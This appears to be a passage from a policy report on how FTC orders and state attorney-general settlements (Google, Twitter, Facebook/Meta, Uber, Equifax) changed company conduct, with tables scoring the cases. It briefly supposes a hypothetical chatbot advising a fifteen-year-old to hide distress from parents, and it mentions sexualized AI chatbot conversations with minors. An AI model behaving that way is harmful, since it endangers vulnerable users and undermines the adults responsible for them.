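The order lasts 20 years. Orders in security cases follow the same pattern but require a security program instead of a privacy program. Some companies get shorter terms. Frostwire, which made file-sharing software, had to report to the FTC for only three years, according to *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014). It also had to send out a patch for settings that had exposed people's files to strangers. Anyone could check whether the patch worked, but a "comprehensive privacy program" is harder to check.

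### Do settlements make law?

When Solove and Hartzog wrote, the FTC had issued more than 170 privacy complaints, and only one had led to a judicial opinion. Of the 154 complaints they reviewed, all but six came with a settlement. They argue that the settlements still came to work like common law, the rules that judges build up case by case. The FTC publishes each complaint with its order and rarely contradicts an earlier order. Lawyers study the wording and tell clients what to avoid. Toby Levin, a former FTC attorney, told them that the intended audience for an order was "every similarly situated company". If that's right, one order can change the conduct of many companies that the FTC never sues.

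ICLE's *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC “Common Law” of Data Security* argues that the FTC's process differs so much from a civil trial that it probably produces different rules than courts would. A company may settle to avoid publicity even if it has a good defense. David Vladeck, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, told Solove and Hartzog that his staff wouldn't bring a close case, so the settlements also provide little guidance on borderline conduct.

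Solove and Hartzog describe well how privacy lawyers behaved, but the orders reached through settlements had weaknesses that litigation exposed. For most of two decades the FTC barely changed the language of its security orders, according to the Atlantic Council's *“Reasonable” Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases*, a study of cases from 2002 to 2024. The orders became more specific only after LabMD challenged its order in court and won. Settlements are also easier to abandon than precedents, as the Rytr case showed.

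### Google and the Safari cookies

According to the FTC, Google soon violated its order. Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that Safari's default settings would block its tracking cookies, small files that let advertisers follow people between websites. In February 2012, four months after the order became final, Stanford researcher Jonathan Mayer showed that Google was getting around those settings.

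By August 2012, Google had agreed to disable the cookies and pay $22.5 million, about four hours of its revenue that year, without admitting a violation. The earlier order sped up the case and made the penalty possible, since a first deception would normally have carried none.

The FTC doesn't appear to have penalized Google under the 2011 order again. The 2019 YouTube case involved a different law, which covers children's data. Google may have become more careful, or later violations may have been harder for outsiders to spot.

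### Twitter and the security phone numbers

The FTC's order against Twitter followed two break-ins in 2009, when hackers took administrative control of the service and could send messages from any account, including Barack Obama's. Twitter had to set up a security program and have outsiders assess it every two years for ten years.

The FTC later alleged that from 2013 to 2019, Twitter asked people for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts and then used them to target advertising. More than 140 million people supplied this information. Twitter itself disclosed the misuse in October 2019, after several rounds of assessments were due.

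In September 2019, Twitter stopped using security phone numbers to target ads, two months after the FTC publicly accused Facebook of the same practice. Twitter said it had discovered a mistake. But the timing fits Solove and Hartzog's theory that companies learn from other companies' cases, even though Twitter had been under its own FTC order for eight years.

Twitter paid $150 million in May 2022, about 11 days' revenue and a little over $1 for each person affected. The government kept the money. A new order barred Twitter from profiting from data it had collected deceptively and required it to let people secure their accounts without giving a phone number.

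The best evidence that an FTC order changed behavior comes from the months after Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Musk told staff to give outside writers full access to the company's internal systems. In a 2024 letter to Congress, FTC chair Lina Khan said that security employees had intervened. The writers instead had to rely on employees to search the systems for them. The top privacy, security and compliance officials had already resigned, so the order's effect depended on the remaining employees' willingness to resist their new owner.

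### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

The FTC's 2011 complaint against Facebook described the weakness behind the later Cambridge Analytica scandal. A user could restrict information to friends, but the apps those friends used could still collect it. Under the 2012 order, Facebook had to describe its privacy settings truthfully and get consent before sharing information more widely than those settings allowed. Facebook kept giving apps access to friends' data for several more years.

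About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz, and its developer used their connections to collect the data that reached Cambridge Analytica. This affected up to 87 million users, or more than 300 for every person who installed the quiz.

Facebook hadn't told the FTC about the problem, but the assessments required by the order should have caught it. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) assessed Facebook's privacy program for the period from February 2015 to February 2017, as Renda reported for Courthouse News. *The Guardian* revealed the data transfer during that period, in December 2015. PwC still concluded that Facebook's controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness", according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which obtained a redacted copy of the assessment (EPIC (2018)).

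In emails that EPIC later obtained, FTC staff complained that PwC's 2015 assessment didn't show how Facebook had dealt with the companies it bought. This was a large omission, because Facebook had bought the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. Staff raised similar concerns about the 2017 assessment, but the FTC didn't confirm its investigation of Facebook until March 2018, after further press reports.

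### What the assessors actually checked

Gray (2018) offers an explanation for the clean reports in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, which compares the public versions of the Google and Facebook assessments with the orders and professional auditing standards. Both companies had chosen attestation, a form of review in which managers make statements about their privacy program and the assessor looks for evidence to support them.

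Google's assessor tested seven general points, including whether Google had a written privacy program and employees working on it. The first report covered search, email, YouTube and all of Google's other services in 22 pages. The period it reviewed included the months of the Safari violation, but the public version doesn't mention the violation.

A company could pass this kind of review and still mistreat its users. If the hypothetical chatbot company said it had a procedure for reviewing conversations with teenagers, an assessor might confirm that the document existed and that staff had been trained on it. The review would not require anyone to test the chatbot by posing as a teenager.

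Gray worked from heavily redacted reports and couldn't see the companies' contracts with their assessors, so some tests may have been more demanding than they look. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* identifies her as a former FTC lawyer who had moved to DuckDuckGo, which competes with Google in search. But other reporting supports her main point. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that a company could choose the standard for its own assessment and change it the next time, as Facebook did. Written policies often counted as evidence.

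The assessor also has a commercial reason to be agreeable, because the company chooses and pays it. The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle points out that accounting and security firms have built a lucrative business on these reviews (abstract reprinted in *Hoofnagle on Assessing the FTC’s Privacy Assessments*).

### The $5 billion settlement

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the 2012 order. The penalty equaled about a month of Facebook's 2018 revenue and, by the FTC's count, was almost 20 times the previous record for a privacy case. In return, the FTC agreed to resolve any claims that Facebook or its officers had violated the 2012 order or the FTC Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facebook’s $5 Billion Privacy Settlement with the Federal Trade Commission* (2019).

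The FTC meant the new order to fix the old one by making named people responsible for compliance. Facebook had to create a privacy committee of independent directors. Mark Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers had to certify every quarter that its privacy program met the order's terms, and a false certification could bring criminal penalties. Facebook also had to review the privacy risks of each new product before launch. The assessor had to gather its own evidence instead of relying mainly on what managers said, and the FTC gained a say in choosing the assessor.

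The commissioners approved the deal 3–2. Rohit Chopra, a Democrat, argued in his dissent that Facebook had broken the order because it profits from collecting as much data as it can, and that the settlement did not change this incentive. Facebook could still decide how much data to collect, as long as it documented the decision. Chopra also opposed protecting executives whom the FTC had not fully investigated. Rebecca Slaughter, the other Democrat, wanted to sue both Facebook and Zuckerberg. She thought the penalty was too small and the release from other claims too broad.

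The three Republicans in the majority replied that a lawsuit would have taken years, left users without new protections in the meantime and probably produced a smaller penalty. They also said that the FTC couldn't rewrite a company's business model when Congress had passed no general privacy law.

The majority was probably right about what a federal court would have ordered in 2019. Judges had never approved anything close to $5 billion in such a case. But in October 2026 a New Mexico state judge ordered Meta, Facebook's parent, to pay $25 billion over privacy claims that included statements made after Cambridge Analytica, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. That case relied on different law and came seven years later, so it doesn't prove that the FTC should have gone to trial.

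The dissenters were more persuasive about the release of claims against executives. The FTC had most of its bargaining power before it signed the settlement, and it gave up those claims without first questioning Zuckerberg under oath.

### The FTC tries to tighten the order

Facebook's new assessor found several gaps and weaknesses in its privacy program, according to JD Supra's summary of the FTC's allegations. The FTC alleged that some app developers had kept access to users' data until mid-2020, although Facebook had promised in 2018 to cut off apps that people no longer used. It also accused Facebook of misleading parents about whom children could talk to on its Messenger Kids app.

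On May 3, 2023, the FTC voted 3–0 to begin reopening the order, using its power to change final orders when facts, law or the public interest require it (FTC, 2023). It proposed to bar Meta from making money from the data of anyone under 18, and from releasing new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program met the order's terms.

Alvaro Bedoya, one of the three commissioners who voted to proceed, doubted that the FTC could ban Facebook from profiting from minors' data. He said the agency had to show a connection between the original order, the later violations and the new terms, as MediaPost's *FTC Seeks To Prohibit Facebook From Harnessing Minors' Data* reported. The ban looked hard to connect with the violations, which mostly concerned app developers. The Messenger Kids problem did concern children, but Facebook had fixed it before the 2019 order took effect.

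Meta tried to stop the FTC from reopening its 2019 settlement. In March 2024 the D.C. Circuit (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to pause the proceeding, which it called the "third round" in a long exchange over the company's orders. Meta sent the FTC a 179-page response the next month (Meta, 2024). But in May 2025 the appeals court revived Meta's lawsuit against the reopening because the settlement had gone through a federal court, which still had authority over it, according to MLex's *Meta's US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived* (2025).

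The Trump administration has continued to pursue the case. In April 2026 it asked the trial court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop the FTC, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). In November, Meta's lawyer told the judge that only his court could oversee the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. None of the proposed terms binds Meta more than three and a half years after the FTC's vote.

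The FTC can loosen an order quickly if the company agrees, but tightening one can take years in court. AI developers change their products every few months, so an order against one should state in advance what happens after a bad assessment. For example, it could require the company to suspend a feature until it passes a new test.

### 101 cases in ten years

Three famous companies might not be typical. GAO's *Internet Privacy* (2019) covers more cases, counting 101 internet privacy actions that the FTC filed between July 2008 and June 2018. GAO started with a list from the FTC and added cases from the FTC's website. It left out cases under the laws on credit reports and financial privacy, and couldn't confirm that it had found every remaining case.

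Companies settled nearly all of the 101 cases, and most paid nothing. Fifteen paid COPPA penalties totaling $12.7 million. Other payment orders totaled $136.1 million, but $104.5 million of that was a single judgment that the FTC suspended because the defendants couldn't pay. Google's Safari penalty was another $22.5 million, which leaves about $9 million for the other non-COPPA orders over ten years.

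In GAO's count, only 14 of the 101 settlements required an outside audit, and only two cases alleged that a company had broken an earlier order. The count doesn't show whether almost all companies complied or the FTC rarely learned of violations. Violations could have gone undetected because few companies had an outside assessor, and Facebook's assessor had passed the company.

The Atlantic Council's study is more useful on whether settlements deter other companies. It compared 44 complaints about poor security. In 20 of them, dating from 2005 to 2024, the FTC criticized companies for storing consumers' information without encryption. Companies could have learned from the first few settlements that the FTC objected to this, yet the agency was still finding it nearly 20 years later.

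That is a discouraging sign, but it doesn't measure deterrence. The Atlantic Council looked only at companies that got caught, and thousands of others may have encrypted their data because their lawyers had read those settlements. A better study would follow similar companies before and after the FTC issued an order against one of them and record what the others changed.

In January 2020 the FTC responded to criticism of its orders by announcing more specific security requirements, stricter duties for assessors and yearly certifications by senior managers. Sperry (2020), in *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go*, argued that the agency also had to reconsider how it develops and supports its claims. The FTC's changes came too late to affect the cases in GAO's count.

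### Deleting the algorithm

A company's promise to change its conduct does little if it can keep what it built with data it shouldn't have had. The FTC dealt with this problem in its 2021 case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The agency alleged that Everalbum had told people it wouldn't apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, although it was on by default for most users. Everalbum had also used some of the photos to develop facial recognition technology that it sold to other businesses.

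Everalbum paid nothing, but it had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, along with any facial recognition models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. The company, by then called Paravision, said it had released a new model in September 2020 that didn't use Ever's data. The FTC announced the settlement four months later. So the company lost an older product, and the order probably hurt it much less than it would have a year or two earlier.

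In 2022 the FTC used the same remedy with Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children owned by WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. The FTC alleged that Kurbo had collected data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. WW agreed to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it. Rite Aid agreed to a similar requirement the following year. All these companies settled, so no court had to decide the limits of the FTC's power to impose the remedy.

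A deletion order would be harder to apply to a large language model. Everalbum's models learned faces from a known collection of photos, while a language model may learn from trillions of words, and no particular part of it holds what it learned from one teenager's conversations. Developers can try to make a model "unlearn" selected data without retraining it from scratch, but supposedly removed material can sometimes be recovered, so an order that accepted unlearning would need a test for whether it had worked.

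The cost depends on when the company used the data. Suppose the hypothetical company spent $300 million training a general model and another $2 million adapting it with users' conversations. If it misused teenagers' conversations only in the adaptation, the FTC could make it discard the adapted version and return to the general model. That order would be affordable and fairly easy to describe. If the conversations went into the general model, the same remedy would require the company to destroy a $300 million model over what might be a tiny fraction of its training data. A judge might well refuse to order that, and the company would have strong reason to fight it.

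Deletion also requires records that show an assessor which data went into which version of a model, and whether the company used one model's answers to train another. The FTC could ask for training records early in an investigation and require the company to keep different sources of data separate from then on. These steps would make a later deletion order possible to enforce, although no order against the company could recall copies of a model it had already published for anyone to download.

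### The record on the five tests

The three repeat cases did best on different tests, and none of them compensated users.

| Test | Google, 2012 | Twitter, 2022 | Facebook, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed conduct | Disabled the cookies | New limits on security data, and staff resisted a risky instruction | New product reviews and certifications, same business model |
| Compensation | None | None | None from the FTC |
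| Deterrence | About four hours' revenue | About 11 days' revenue | About a month's revenue |
| Speed | Six months after exposure | Nine years after the misuse began | More than three years after the first press report |
| Compliance that outsiders can check | Weak | Better on paper | Stronger, and the assessor reported gaps |

Facebook users eventually got money from a $725 million private settlement. The FTC's penalties for violating its orders went to the Treasury, so a user harmed by a second violation was no better off than one harmed by the first.

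Deterrence is the hardest test to judge. Facebook's $5 billion penalty didn't trouble investors much, and its share price rose when news of the figure leaked. Most other companies in GAO's count faced only legal fees and some paperwork for a first violation.

The orders have a better record on compliance that outsiders can check. Under the 2012 order, Facebook's assessor approved its privacy program during the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The 2019 order required independent evidence, and a new assessor reported gaps within a few years. The new wording made a difference, but the FTC still hasn't managed to use those findings to impose new limits on the company.

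## What have state privacy, security and child-safety cases achieved?

State attorneys general have collected far larger sums for privacy and child-safety violations than the FTC has, but the size of the payment has often not matched the strength of the safeguards. Texas won billions of dollars from Meta and Google but asked for few changes, while California won a few million from smaller cases and secured precise changes. Meta's child-safety settlement of August 2026 combined a very large payment with detailed product rules, most of which Meta did not yet have to follow in early December.

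### Attorneys general as policymakers

In *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (2016), the law professor Danielle Citron argued that these officials were making much of the country's privacy policy and that scholars had overlooked them. She interviewed attorneys general and their staff and obtained documents from their offices through public records requests. She called the offices laboratories of privacy enforcement because they could try a legal theory locally and then spread it through multistate actions.

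Much of this work happened without a lawsuit. In 2012 Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, persuaded Apple, Google and four other companies to give apps in their stores a place to post a privacy policy, so that people could read it before downloading. The change also benefited people far outside California. Harris later sued Delta Air Lines because its app had no privacy policy, but California's courts dismissed the case, ruling that federal airline law preempted it.

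Citron's interviews and documents are good evidence of what attorneys general did and what companies promised them, but weaker evidence that fewer people came to harm.

### Did breach-notification laws reduce identity theft?

There is better evidence on harm for state data breach laws, which require companies to tell people about certain leaks of their personal data. California's law took effect in 2003, and every state now has one. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, uses the fact that states adopted these laws at different times. It compares changes in identity theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 between states that had adopted a law and states that had not. This method removes fixed differences between states and nationwide trends.

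"Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?" estimated that state disclosure laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. Most identity theft has other causes, such as a stolen wallet or a dishonest relative. If breaches caused a fifth of all cases, the laws would have reduced the total by only about 1.2 percent.

The true effect could be larger or smaller. Many victims never complain to the FTC, and a notice may prompt more of them to do so, which would hide part of the improvement. A national company that has to notify Californians may also notify its customers in states without a law, so they may have benefited too. The study also couldn't separate the effect of companies tightening their security from the effect of customers watching their bank statements more closely.

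The laws might not help the family in the hypothetical chatbot case. Most cover a name combined with particular items, such as a Social Security number, a bank account or, in some states, medical information, so a teenager's description of being lonely may not be covered.

### Two multistate settlements

A notification law also depends on companies admitting to a breach. In late 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers, including the license numbers of about 600,000 American drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and kept quiet for a year, until a new chief executive disclosed the breach in November 2017.

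All 50 states and the District of Columbia settled with Uber ten months later for $148 million, about five days' revenue. Uber had to obey the notification laws, strengthen its passwords, protect data it kept on other companies' systems, and hire an outside firm to assess its security. It also had to give employees a way to report ethical concerns. The states divided the money, and some, including Pennsylvania and Illinois, gave $100 to each affected driver. Riders generally got nothing.

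In August 2018 the Associated Press reported that Google kept storing people's movements after they turned off a setting called Location History, because a second setting also recorded them. More than four years later, in November 2022, Google settled with forty states for $391.5 million, about 12 hours of its revenue. The money went to the states rather than to the people Google had tracked. The settlement also required Google to explain location tracking whenever a user changed one of the settings, stop hiding key facts about it, and publish a page on what it collects.

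Arizona had sued alone in 2020 and settled for $85 million, a month before 40 other states reached a settlement in which their average share was less than $10 million.

### Texas and the billion-dollar settlements

Texas won an even larger settlement on its own in July 2024, when Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion over five years because Facebook had captured the facial geometry of people in users' photos without their consent. It was the largest sum a single state had ever obtained, according to Townhall's *Texas AG Ken Paxton Secures Massive Settlement With Meta in Privacy Lawsuit* (2024), and the first settlement under Texas's 2009 biometric data law.

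The settlement was large in large part because that law allows a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, and a court wouldn't have to find that anyone lost money. If Facebook had scanned the faces of ten million Texans and a court had counted one violation for each person, the maximum penalty would have been $250 billion. Meta settled for about half of one percent of that.

The Texas case changed little about Facebook, however, because Meta had shut down the face recognition system in November 2021, three months before the state sued. The Week's *Meta agrees to $1.4 billion settlement with Texas* also describes the practice as discontinued. The settlement's main term on future conduct set up a process for Meta to raise new uses of biometric data with the attorney general.

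In May 2025, Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion to settle claims the state brought in 2022 over location tracking, Google's "incognito" browsing mode and biometric data. The money went to the state and equaled about a day and a half of Google's revenue. Google said it had changed the policies in question long before and that the settlement required no new product changes.

A large payment can deter other companies even when the company paying it has already abandoned the practice. Two separate billion-dollar payments now give developers a financial reason to ask for Texans' consent before training a model on their faces or voices.

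### California's smaller, more exact orders

California's privacy act lets people tell a company to stop selling or sharing their data. The attorney general has enforced it against companies whose opt-outs didn't work.

| Company | Date | Payment | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthline, a health website | July 2025 | $1.55 million | Working opt-outs, and no sharing of article titles that suggest a reader's diagnosis |
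| Jam City, a maker of mobile games | November 2025 | $1.4 million | Opt-outs inside its games, and no sale of data on users under 16 without consent |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million | Opt-outs that apply across a user's devices and its streaming services |

All three payments went to California, and Disney's equaled about 15 minutes of the company's revenue. The Disney case grew out of a review of streaming services that the state had begun two years earlier. Texas's two settlements were worth nearly 500 times as much as these three combined.

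But outsiders can test whether a company follows California's terms. A researcher can click the opt-out and see whether the app still sends data to advertisers, which is a better check than reading an assessor's report on whether the company has a privacy program. The Jam City term also protects fifteen-year-olds, whom COPPA does not cover. If the hypothetical chatbot company had been selling its teenage users' data, California could have demanded the same.

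### The case against Meta

Meta's 2026 settlement grew out of a federal suit that states jointly filed in October 2023. The Texas Tribune (2026) counts 33 states in that suit, and PBS News reports that nine other attorneys general sued in their own states. *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) sorts the federal allegations into three kinds: that Meta deceived people about the risks of Facebook and Instagram, that it unfairly used features that made minors use the platforms compulsively, and that it collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

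The states based their claims on Meta's product design and the company's own statements to avoid a Section 230 defense, according to Fortune (2026). In 2024, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers granted only part of Meta's motion to dismiss. She found that the alleged "yearslong public campaign of deception" fit readily within the states' laws, as the order on FindLaw shows.

The trial began in Oakland on August 18, 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. They sought roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to Calvert. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified about internal surveys of how often users met bullying, self-harm and violence. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had just started testifying when the two sides settled on August 26. Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment the same day, according to PPC Land (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

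The settlement ended a trial that could have run through October, so the public did not hear from the remaining witnesses. This trial and earlier ones in California and New Mexico still made thousands of Meta's internal documents public, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). No FTC consent order against Facebook had led to such a release.

### What Meta has to pay

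California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists 47 states (all but Florida, New Mexico and Texas), the District of Columbia and three territories as signatories.

The headline figure for Meta's multistate settlement was $17.1 billion over ten years, but *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the guaranteed part at $12 billion. Meta gave higher figures, about $12.7 billion guaranteed and $5.3 billion conditional, according to Scientific American. Those figures probably include Texas's separate settlement, because they add up to the $18 billion that AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) gives for the two settlements together.

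Meta owes the conditional money only if its rivals accept similar limits on teenagers and pay comparable sums, about $5.3 billion each for TikTok and YouTube's owner, Google. Accounts differ on whether Snap must also join. The rivals can adopt the limits in a settlement, because a law requires them, or voluntarily, with verification. A new app could undo the condition if it had at least five million teenage users who spent at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months.

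The money goes to the states, for purposes such as youth mental health and after-school programs. California expects $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion, and its legislature and governor will decide how to spend much of it. Families receive nothing directly, but individuals and school districts can continue their own lawsuits.

### What Meta has to change

Teenagers can use Facebook and Instagram for a combined two hours a day, and the apps lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either limit. If the rivals join, the daily limit falls to one hour and the lockout runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

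Meta must also silence notifications during school hours, hide like counts, block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and offer teenagers a feed that doesn't use their personal data to choose posts. It must answer 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Within a year, it must be able to distinguish between children under 13, teenagers and adults to a set standard of accuracy. The judgment also forbids Meta from misleading people about its safety features.

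These terms are far more specific than the "comprehensive privacy program" in Facebook's 2012 FTC order. For example, a parent can see whether Instagram locks at midnight. But PPC Land reports that Meta has six months to make the product changes, until about the end of February 2027, so the terms can't yet be counted as changed conduct.

The Meta settlement leaves some of the riskiest features in place. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that it does not cover infinite scroll, which keeps loading new posts. The child advocacy group Fairplay wanted Meta to turn off recommendation algorithms by default because they can connect children with predators. It also thought the deal relied too much on parents. A teenager whose parents never open the settings still gets the default limits, which is a gain, but has to find the safer feed without their help.

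A time limit would solve only part of the problem with a chatbot. If the hypothetical company had copied Meta's terms, the fifteen-year-old could have talked to the chatbot for at most two hours, and not after midnight. But within the first ten minutes, the chatbot could still have advised hiding the distress from the parents.

### Who checks

Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices must agree on an independent auditor. The auditor can question Meta's staff, examine its systems and raw data, and take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding.

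According to the Oregon Department of Justice, the auditor and the states will check both that Meta makes the changes and that they work. PricewaterhouseCoopers had much less to work with when it approved Facebook's privacy program during the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Béjar also wanted Meta to be required to reduce harm, as measured by someone other than Meta. Without that requirement, Meta could comply with every term while teenagers experienced as much bullying as before.

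The settlement has two other gaps. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies social media, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents and researchers may therefore never see the data. The auditor also serves for five years, according to *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026), while most of Meta's duties last ten. For the last five years, the states will need another way to find out what Meta is doing.

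### Florida's objection and the states' defense

*Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement Over Alleged Harm* (Eastman, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the deal a "weak payoff attempt". Newsday quoted a post in which he also said the "payouts are peanuts" compared with the harm to children.

He has a point, given Meta's size. The company took in $201 billion in 2025, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*, so the guaranteed $12 billion is about three weeks' revenue. The FTC's $5 billion penalty in 2019 was about a month's revenue at the time. Meta also has ten years to pay. If it pays in equal yearly installments and could otherwise earn 5 percent on the money, the $12 billion is equivalent to paying about $9.3 billion today.

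The states defend the Meta settlement by pointing to its size and how soon it will change the product. Georgia Attorney General's *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026) describes it as the largest state consumer protection settlement apart from those with tobacco companies in the 1990s. California's Rob Bonta stressed that Meta would make the changes "within months". If the states had won at trial, Meta could have appealed for years while children kept using the old product.

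I'd-rather-have-the-rules reasoning like Bonta's is stronger than Georgia's comparison with tobacco, because a record sum says little about a company that earns record revenue.

New Mexico's results give Florida better support. In August a judge there added $567 million to the jury's $375 million after ruling that Meta had created a public nuisance. The total is about $450 per resident, while California's share of the settlement is $38 to $54 per resident. New Mexico also won a $25 billion privacy judgment in October. But an appeal could reduce or erase any of these awards, a risk the settling states don't face.

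New Mexico also won terms that the others lack. Its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino that the state had secured a ban in court on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot conversations with minors, and that the national settlement omits it. For AI products, this is the most important omission in the deal.

### Pressure on TikTok and YouTube

Calvert, a technology policy fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, calls the settlement a ten-year experiment. He thinks it gives Google and TikTok a way to avoid future suits, since each can pay about $5.3 billion and change its product instead of fighting the states in court. Meta gains if they agree, because teenagers who reach its time limit will have fewer other platforms to switch to. In its announcement, Meta (2026) urged both companies to adopt the same measures.

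Calvert also reports the criticism that this is "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning Meta used a case against itself to write rules for its competitors. The danger is real because Meta can claim any easier terms that a state gives a rival, so a state that compromises with TikTok may weaken its own deal with Meta. The states also have a reason not to hold out for better terms, since they stand to collect billions if the rivals accept the existing ones.

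A different objection, published in Lawfare, is that the states used a settlement to get around the Constitution's protection of free speech, because a federal appeals court had blocked a California law with a similar rule on like counts. Zweifel-Keegan describes the settlement more favorably, as a framework that lawmakers had long sought but couldn't require. Meta can waive its right to object, but TikTok and YouTube haven't done so. If either refuses the terms, the states may struggle to get a judge to impose some of them.

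### Texas's separate agreement

Texas settled with Meta on the same day for more than $1 billion. The product terms are much the same, with a default two-hour limit, stricter age checks, hidden likes and no notifications during school hours, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Texas AG Paxton Announces $1 Billion-Plus Meta Settlement* (2026). The money is meant for youth mental health and crisis services, digital literacy, after-school programs and school grants, according to Axios' *Texas gets $1 billion in landmark Meta settlement* (2026).

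Fox 26 Houston's *Meta to pay Texas over $1 billion, overhaul teen features* notes that the Meta settlement was Texas's third technology settlement above $1 billion. This time, acting alone doesn't seem to have won Texas more money per resident. A little over $1 billion is roughly $32 per Texan, somewhat less than California's minimum share per resident.

### Bigger sums or better terms?

States acting alone have won the most money per resident, usually with a statute that sets a high penalty for each violation or a jury willing to count many violations. Coalitions have been better at changing products. A company gains more from one set of rules for 47 states than from a deal with one state, so it has reason to concede more. New Mexico is the exception. It got both a large sum per resident and product changes, but it had to win in court first.

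Texas and California account for most of the single-state settlements described here, but Oregon and Nebraska led the Google location case, and New Mexico, with about two million people, was the first state to take Meta to trial over harm to children. Citron had earlier found that a small group of offices with specialist staff drove privacy enforcement. Expertise and a strong statute seem to matter more than population, although a small state may need outside lawyers to finish such a large case. Other states can then join the settlement without having prepared for trial.

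| Case | Changed conduct | Compensation | Deterrence | Speed | Compliance that outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | New security duties | $100 for some drivers | Five days' revenue | Ten months after disclosure | Outside assessor |
| Google location, 2022 | Clearer settings | None | 12 hours' revenue | Four years after exposure | Good for the notices, weaker for stored data |
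| Texas and Meta, 2024 | Practice had already ended | None | Three days' revenue | Two and a half years after the suit | Little to check |
| Texas and Google, 2025 | No new product changes | None | A day and a half's revenue | About three years after the first suit | Little to check |
| California and Disney, 2026 | Working opt-outs | None | 15 minutes' revenue | Two years after the review began | Anyone can test the opt-out |
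| Meta child safety, 2026 | Extensive, but not yet due | Youth programs, nothing paid directly | Three weeks' revenue, over ten years | Nearly three years after the suit | Strong auditor, confidential reports |

Compensation has been the weakest result of these cases, and changing the law could improve it. Illinois lets individuals sue over the misuse of biometric data, and Facebook users there shared a $650 million private settlement over the company's face recognition system, with most claimants getting nearly $400 each. Texas collected more than twice as much from Meta over the same system, but its law lets only the attorney general sue, and the Texans whose faces Facebook had scanned received no payment.

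## What happened when several authorities pursued the same company?

When several authorities pursued the same company, most of the money went to those whose laws allowed a fine. The FTC couldn't fine the credit bureau Equifax over a data breach, but the CFPB and the states could and did. General Motors agreed to pay states more than $230 million over conduct it had settled with the FTC without paying anything. In the YouTube case, the FTC collected most of the money because it was enforcing COPPA, which allows a penalty for a first violation.

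Cases in which several authorities pursued the same company allow fairer comparisons than settlements with different companies. Texas got more from Meta than the FTC has got from almost anyone, but Texas may just have had a better case. That explanation mostly doesn't apply when every authority is looking at the same facts.

### What the Equifax hearings revealed

Equifax announced in September 2017 that hackers had taken the personal data of more than 140 million people, including Social Security numbers and dates of birth. Few of them had chosen to deal with Equifax, because lenders send it most of its data.

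Richard Smith, who had just stepped down as chief executive of Equifax, testified at four hearings in the first week of October. He said the government had warned in March of a flaw in widely used web software, and that Equifax's policy gave staff 48 hours to fix it. According to Smith, one employee failed to pass the warning on and a later scan missed the flaw. The hackers got in in May and stayed until the end of July.

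Later findings undercut his emphasis on one employee. In December 2018, after more than a year of document review and interviews, the Republican staff of the House Oversight Committee called the breach "entirely preventable". Equifax had let a security certificate lapse for 19 months, so a tool meant to inspect network traffic couldn't detect the data leaving. When Equifax employees renewed the certificate, they noticed the intruders almost at once.

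Three weeks after Smith's testimony, the Senate voted 51–50 to cancel a CFPB rule that would have stopped financial companies from using arbitration clauses to block class actions. But in May 2018, Congress helped the victims by making it free to freeze their credit, which lets them stop a thief from opening accounts in their name.

### What each authority got from Equifax

Equifax settled with the FTC, the CFPB, 48 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico on the same day in July 2019. It agreed to pay at least $575 million and potentially up to $700 million, according to the FTC.

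| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fund for consumers | $300 million, plus up to $125 million if that ran out |
| States, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico | $175 million |
| CFPB | $100 million |
| FTC | Nothing |

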